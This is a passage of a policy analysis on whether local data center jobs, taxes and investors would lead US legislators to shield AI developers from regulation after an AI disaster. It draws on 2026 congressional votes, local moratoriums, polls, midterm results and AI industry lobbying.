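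The companies are also borrowing more. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that their capital spending will exceed the cash from their operations for the first time in 2026. Banks, private credit funds and investors in property companies are providing much of the remaining money, which gives them a financial interest in the industry wherever the data centers are.

Shareholders may have the biggest stake. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT launched in 2022. When Furman added the rise in AI stocks to his simulation, the gain in GDP doubled to about 0.6 percent. His model implies that if the construction boom ended and the stock gains vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, without a recession. Furman cautions that this is only one model. Carollo,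 Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the effects on employment have been small and mixed so far.

Shareholders, like suppliers in the widest contractor networks, live in every district. They gain from the profits of particular companies, so their interest is closer to an interest in AI itself than a county's interest in a data center is. But most also hold many other stocks, and few will see a fall in their retirement account as harm their representative did to the district.

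### A stake in the building or in the AI

When the Pentagon ends an aircraft program, the workers on its production line need their company to win other work. Data center staff maintain power, cooling and servers, and their work is much the same whichever model the servers run. Loudoun County taxes a server at the same rate whether it runs a chatbot or a payroll system. If an AI model killed people and regulators withdrew it, the building's owner could run another model on the same chips or rent the space to someone else, and the district would keep its jobs and tax revenue.

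A representative with data centers in their district could vote to withdraw a dangerous model, or to punish the company that made it, with little harm to local voters, because the data centers would need only a new customer. Defenders of the shuttle's workforce, by contrast, needed Congress to order a new rocket before they could let the shuttle go.

This is easiest at sites whose owners rent to many customers, such as the 108 that Bahar and Wright list for Digital Realty and Equinix. Amazon's cloud business, the largest operator in the atlas with 176 buildings, also runs other companies' software.

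The argument is weaker for laws that would reduce demand for AI computing in general. A long pause on training larger models could leave many data centers short of customers at once, and Loudoun's tax revenue would fall as companies stopped buying new equipment. Legislators from such places would have a local reason to oppose the pause, even if they did not care which company's models survived.

Richland's interest is tied more closely to one company. Meta plans to make Hyperion, the computing cluster at the site, its largest for training AI. Until 2036, many of the construction jobs, and the sales tax that comes with them, depend on Meta continuing to spend. Few other companies could use 5 gigawatts in one place. The site is also far from big cities, which matters little for training but makes it less suited to running models for customers. Van Nieuwerburgh lists dependence on a few tenants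 and uncertain resale values among the risks for investors, and a parish that has planned its budget around one tenant faces much the same risk.

Richland needs Meta to keep using the site, but it doesn't need Meta to keep any particular model. After an accident, Meta could drop the model involved and use the same computers to train its successor or to run its social networks and advertising.

A district's interests are tied most closely to an AI developer's when a data center's only tenant sells nothing but AI models. If regulators shut that company down, the rent would stop, and the landlord, the lenders and the county would all want it back in business unless someone else took the space. As long as sites with enough power are as scarce as they were in 2026, another AI company would probably take it. In a slump there might be no other tenant, and the district would then have nearly as much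 reason to defend the developer as Fort Worth had to defend the V-22.

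## How legislators and voters have treated data centers so far

No AI disaster has yet forced legislators to choose between public safety and a local data center. The nearest evidence comes from the fight over data centers themselves, which became a leading issue in the November 2026 elections. If data centers had a constituency like the shuttle's, their local legislators would defend them and gain votes for it. Some have defended them, but it seems to have won them few votes.

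### Leaders with projects at home

The two most powerful Republicans in the House both come from Louisiana and defend its data centers. In February 2026 Amazon announced a $12 billion project in Shreveport, the largest city in Speaker Mike Johnson's district, and in August it added $6 billion. Portuondo and Brugger quote Johnson as saying that constituents were "delighted" to have data centers. That same month Shreveport residents raised worries about the centers at a town hall meeting.

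Scalise, who cites the teachers' bonuses in Richland Parish, also says that each community should decide for itself whether it wants a data center. That is easier to defend than Curt Weldon's position on the V-22, because Weldon needed representatives of other districts to vote to fund an aircraft built partly in Pennsylvania. If a town in Ohio refuses a data center, Louisiana loses nothing and may even get the project.

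Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, faces more pressure. *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026) describes four counties in his district. Breckinridge and Daviess passed one-year moratoriums on data center construction or applications. Meade voted down a proposal after 3,000 people signed a petition against it. Hancock is going ahead with a project that could bring in $14 billion, on the site of a former aluminum smelter. Some residents there oppose it too, and wrote in their petition that more than 600 smelter workers had been hoping to get their old jobs back.

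Guthrie has tried to satisfy both sides. In June Guthrie opposed major federal restrictions and asked the White House and the FBI to investigate whether China was behind some of the opposition to data centers. But Guthrie also called the residents' concerns fair, and by September was pressing House leaders to pass a bill on who pays for data centers' electricity.

### The vote on power costs

The House passed that bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, by 417 votes to 3 on 16 September 2026. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) explains that it would amend a 1978 energy law to make states consider charging data centers for the grid upgrades they need. States would have two years to decide and could choose to change nothing. House Speaker Mike Johnson's *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) nevertheless said it would "ensure" the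 companies paid.

No member from a district with data centers tried to protect them by voting against the bill. The three who voted no were progressive Democrats, and progressives had complained that the bill was too weak. A change in committee also suggests that the industry had few allies. The first draft covered any customer with very high power demand, and steelmakers and other heavy users objected. The committee narrowed the definition to data centers, and the steelmakers' trade association dropped its objection.

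But the bill would have cost the industry little. More than 300 utilities, technology companies and others had already signed a similar voluntary White House pledge. *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) quotes ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm that thought the bill would mostly reinforce what states were already doing. Legislators from places with data centers could therefore vote for it without hurting their constituents.

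The bill then failed in the Senate. On 17 September Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, but another senator objected. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reported that on 30 September 57 senators voted to take it up, three short of the 60 needed, and 43 voted against. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and wanted a law that made the companies pay.

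All 53 Republicans and four Democrats voted to take up the bill, and the 43 "no" votes came from the rest of the Democratic caucus. Virginia and Oregon, which rank near the top in Bahar and Wright's count of data centers, each have two Democratic senators, and all four voted no. Both of Georgia's senators, also Democrats, voted yes. Many new data centers are being built in Georgia too, but voters there were angry about their power bills, and one of the senators, Jon Ossoff, was running for reelection. If local data centers influenced any of these votes, they did so through the voters who paid for the electricity.

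### Votes on AI itself

A vote on data centers is only indirect evidence of how a legislator would treat a dangerous AI model. In 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into its version of the tax and spending bill. The ban would have helped AI developers everywhere, so legislators from states with a large stake in the industry had a reason to support it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

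All six senators from Virginia, Oregon and Texas voted to let states regulate AI. Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's chief Senate supporter, joined them once it was clear that the ban would lose. Other senators may also have given up early, so the lopsided vote can't rule out some local influence. But senators from the main data center states did not unite behind the ban as the Texas delegation did behind the super collider.

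Another Texan, Representative Greg Casar, an Austin Democrat, backed the opposite policy. In September 2026 he and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Cruz and Casar disagree as their parties and ideologies would predict, even though they come from the same state. Two members are too few to show whether data centers matter, but a full list of the bill's sponsors would allow a better test. If data centers matter, members from states with many of them should sponsor the bill less often than members with similar politics from other states.

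Legislators may also view data centers differently from AI itself. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports the magazine's ratings of every member of Congress, from 1 for an AI skeptic to 5 for a booster. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, but the parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. A Democrat who campaigns against a data center may therefore be no more eager than a Republican colleague to restrict AI models.

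### Polls and local bans

Most Americans don't want a data center near them. In a University of Massachusetts at Amherst survey of 1,000 people in late August 2026, 65 percent opposed an AI data center in their local community, with a margin of error of about three points. Majorities of Democrats (76 percent), independents (71 percent) and Republicans (52 percent) were opposed. Gallup had found about 70 percent opposed in May, and in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction.

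These polls asked about new data centers, so they don't measure how many people would miss an existing one that closed. A Loudoun County homeowner could oppose another building nearby and still want the tax revenue from the existing ones.

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and sided against data centers in 40 of them, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, and each state already has more than 200 working data centers. Five Ohio communities approved outright bans, and four others banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Meta's planned campus in Louisiana is 200 times that size. In one Wisconsin community, any development worth more than $450 million will now need voter approval.

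*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 percent of voters in these contests rejected data centers. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down extra reviews for industrial projects. But citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures, so the votes took place mainly where opponents had already organized, not in towns that were happy with their data centers.

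The bans could leave data centers with fewer but more committed supporters. If towns that dislike data centers keep them out, the companies will build in places like Richland Parish that want them, and those places will depend on them more. Owners of existing data centers may also gain, because a ban on new ones makes theirs scarcer.

### Governors, regulators and tax breaks

Opponents of data centers also won statewide offices. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, reports that the new Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas have promised moratoriums on new data centers. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, adds Maine's governor-elect to the list. In Georgia, Democrats won two seats in 2025 and a third in November 2026 on the five-member commission that regulates utilities, which gave them control for the first time since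 1996. The commission helps decide how much households pay for new power plants and lines.

James Talarico, the Democrat who won a Senate seat in Texas, campaigned to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. The research group Good Jobs First estimates that the exemption costs nearly $3.3 billion. Only the Texas legislature can repeal it, though, not a U.S. senator.

The new governors take office in January 2027. None has yet had to reject a project that a county and its construction workers wanted, a decision that will test their promises better than the campaign did.

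### Races in which data centers counted

Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, defeated Husted in Ohio after calling him "the face of data centers." Brown's advertisements said Husted had given away $2.5 billion to the companies. Husted lost even though he had led the Senate campaign for the Ratepayer Protection Act. Gabe Evans, the Colorado Republican who introduced the act in the House, also lost. So did two of its Republican cosponsors in competitive districts, Jen Kiggans of Virginia and Ryan Mackenzie of Pennsylvania.

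In South Carolina, Annie Andrews won a Senate seat from the Republican Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline." In Michigan, the Republican Senate candidate, Mike Rogers, endorsed a one-year state moratorium in August but lost to Abdul El-Sayed, who supported a local one. Because both Michigan candidates backed a moratorium, voters could not choose between a supporter and an opponent of data centers.

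It is hard to judge how much the issue mattered, because Republicans were losing almost everywhere. Democrats won at least 258 House seats, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). Newsweek found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose had records that favored AI. That figure means little without the same one for the Republicans who won, since support for data centers is common in the party. Ruddock, who welcomed the results, cautions that one issue rarely decides a statewide race and that voters were worried about prices, corruption and immigration enforcement.

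Candidates at least treated data centers as an important issue. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against them, and Republicans in close races pressed their leaders for a vote on power costs. After a fatal accident in the space program, by contrast, legislators whose districts had the work could defend the program without angering their neighbors.

### The industry organizes

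AI companies have tried to use money to make up for some of the support that voters have not given them. Much of the money goes through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that super PACs tied to AI spent $79 million on 68 congressional races.

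Leading the Future, the largest political network funded by the AI industry, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from the AI developer Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

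Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham in South Carolina, the most the network spent on any competitive November race. Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Moore (2026) reports in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* that Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, had $50 million for campaigns in favor of data centers, starting in three battleground states. Adding all the AI super PACs' spending brings the total to $129 million, less than Democrats and their allies spent on advertisements against data centers. Part of the $129 million came from a network that wants tighter rules.

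An alliance with labor may last longer than an advertising campaign. On 28 September the American Infrastructure Alliance (2026) introduced itself as the first nationwide coalition of labor and business for data centers. OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank helped form it. Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, says the alliance aims to work with governments on standards for data centers. Cawley (2026), in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*, says more bluntly that its first job is to stop states from blocking data centers.

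Unions can bring a large number of workers who would notice if the work stopped, which data centers mostly lack. Union members also vote in many districts, including Democratic ones. But construction workers move on when a building is finished, so the unions want more construction. They have a strong reason to fight a moratorium but little reason to care whether regulators let a particular AI model keep running. The alliance began only five weeks before the election, too late for the results to show what it can do.

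### A program needs a yes, and a private company does not

A federal program needs Congress to renew its funding, while private AI work continues unless someone stops it. Stopgap funding laws narrow that difference in practice, but the votes needed to protect the program and the AI work are still very different.

Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so 41 senators can block them. Forty-three senators stopped the Ratepayer Protection Act, which 417 House members had supported. If the president vetoes a bill, one-third plus one of either chamber can sustain the veto, which is 34 senators or 146 representatives if everyone votes. By contrast, supporters of a shuttle or a bomber have to get its money through both chambers every year.

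Some of the programs that Congress ended would have survived under the rules that protect a private industry:

| Program | Votes on ending it | Likely result if Congress had needed to pass a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Super collider, 1993 | House 282–143 to end it, Senate 57–42 to keep it | No ban, because the Senate majority opposed one |
| Yellow Creek booster motor, 1993 | House 401–30 to end it, Senate 53–47 to keep it | No ban, for the same reason |
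| F-22 production, 2009 | Senate 58–40 to end it | No ban, because 58 votes are two short of 60 |

The table is only an illustration, since legislators might have voted differently on a ban, but it shows how much the default matters. The House alone could end the collider, even though most senators wanted to keep it. But either chamber can save a private project by rejecting a ban.

The coalition that blocks an AI ban doesn't have to come from places with data centers. Virginia, Texas and Oregon have almost half of the country's large data centers but only six senators. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) gave an early count of 53 Democratic Senate seats, which leaves Republicans with up to 47. With 47, they could lose six votes and still block a bill. Republicans will have at most 177 House seats, so they could lose up to 31 votes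 there and still sustain a veto.

President Trump is the most likely source of a veto. *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans* (Boudreaux, 2026) describes him as ardently opposed to a moratorium. For the next two years, party loyalty and the president could defeat a federal ban even if data centers created no jobs. If a ban fails, that would therefore be weak evidence that local jobs protect AI.

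Supporters of a ban can get around the 41 senators by attaching it to a spending bill that few members want to hold up. The Senate can also pass some budget measures by a simple majority, though its rules limit what they can contain.

### Who can act without Congress

NASA and the Pentagon were almost the only customers for a shuttle or a V-22, and Congress controlled their budgets. Data centers and AI companies need permission from many more people. County boards can refuse to rezone land, as Meade County did. State regulators can raise the price of power, and legislatures can end tax breaks or pass AI laws, which the Senate's 2025 vote left them free to do. In June 2026, federal energy regulators ordered six regional grid operators to propose new rules for connecting very large customers.

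Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, and insurers can refuse to cover it. Lenders can stop financing new campuses, which matters more now that the largest companies' spending is outpacing their cash from operations. After a disaster, no one would have to give an AI developer the kind of rescue Thiokol got from its repair contract, and the developer's customers could leave.

A county moratorium stops a data center, but the company can run the same model from another state, so the moratorium does little about a dangerous system already in use. A state AI law or a court order applies to the developer more directly, and a large state might change a company's behavior everywhere if the company did not want to run a separate version for that state. Companies would then have a strong reason to ask Congress again for a national law that overrides the states. Passing one takes 60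 senators, so on that question the Senate's rules would work against the industry.

### What to expect after a disaster

If an AI system killed people and Congress considered a long pause on training larger models, training would continue unless the pause became law. To block it, the industry's supporters would need only 41 senators, or a president willing to veto it and a third of one chamber. They could also appeal to rivalry with China, as Guthrie and Evans already do when they defend data centers. The unions would argue for construction jobs, and counties that rely on data center taxes would warn of budget shortfalls.

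Legislators protected the shuttle's workforce partly by writing the bills. The data center industry's best-placed supporters in the House, Guthrie, Johnson and Scalise, will lose that power when Democrats take control of the agenda and committees in January 2027.

Local interests may also add little protection. Voters turned against data centers before any AI disaster, and a disaster would presumably make them angrier. Data centers have few permanent workers, and the people who pay higher power bills outnumber them. The owners of most data centers could also find a new tenant if regulators shut down a single developer.

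A federal ban could stall for months in the Senate while states, courts and customers acted within days or weeks. AI would then be well protected from Congress but only weakly from everyone else, and the location of data centers would have little to do with either.

A bill that forces data centers to pay their own power costs would be a useful test, before any disaster, of whether local data centers influence legislators. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced one in the summer of 2026, and Democrats will soon control both chambers. Virginia's and Oregon's senators could justify voting against the Republican version because it was too weak. If they also oppose or weaken a mandatory bill while other Democrats support it, local data centers are probably influencing them.

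The promised moratoriums will also test whether a local constituency can win against statewide opinion. If the governors of Texas, Georgia and Ohio exempt projects that unions and rural counties want, it will have done so. If they carry out the bans without political consequences, the constituency is weak.

After a disaster, the most informative comparison would be between legislators of the same party with and without large data centers in their districts. Their votes on restricting AI models would matter most, followed by the exceptions they requested. Requests to keep a building open under a new tenant would resemble the shuttle delegations' defense of their workforce. If members who had never shown much interest in AI asked to put the same model back into service, that would be the strongest sign that they were protecting the technology itself because of local money.
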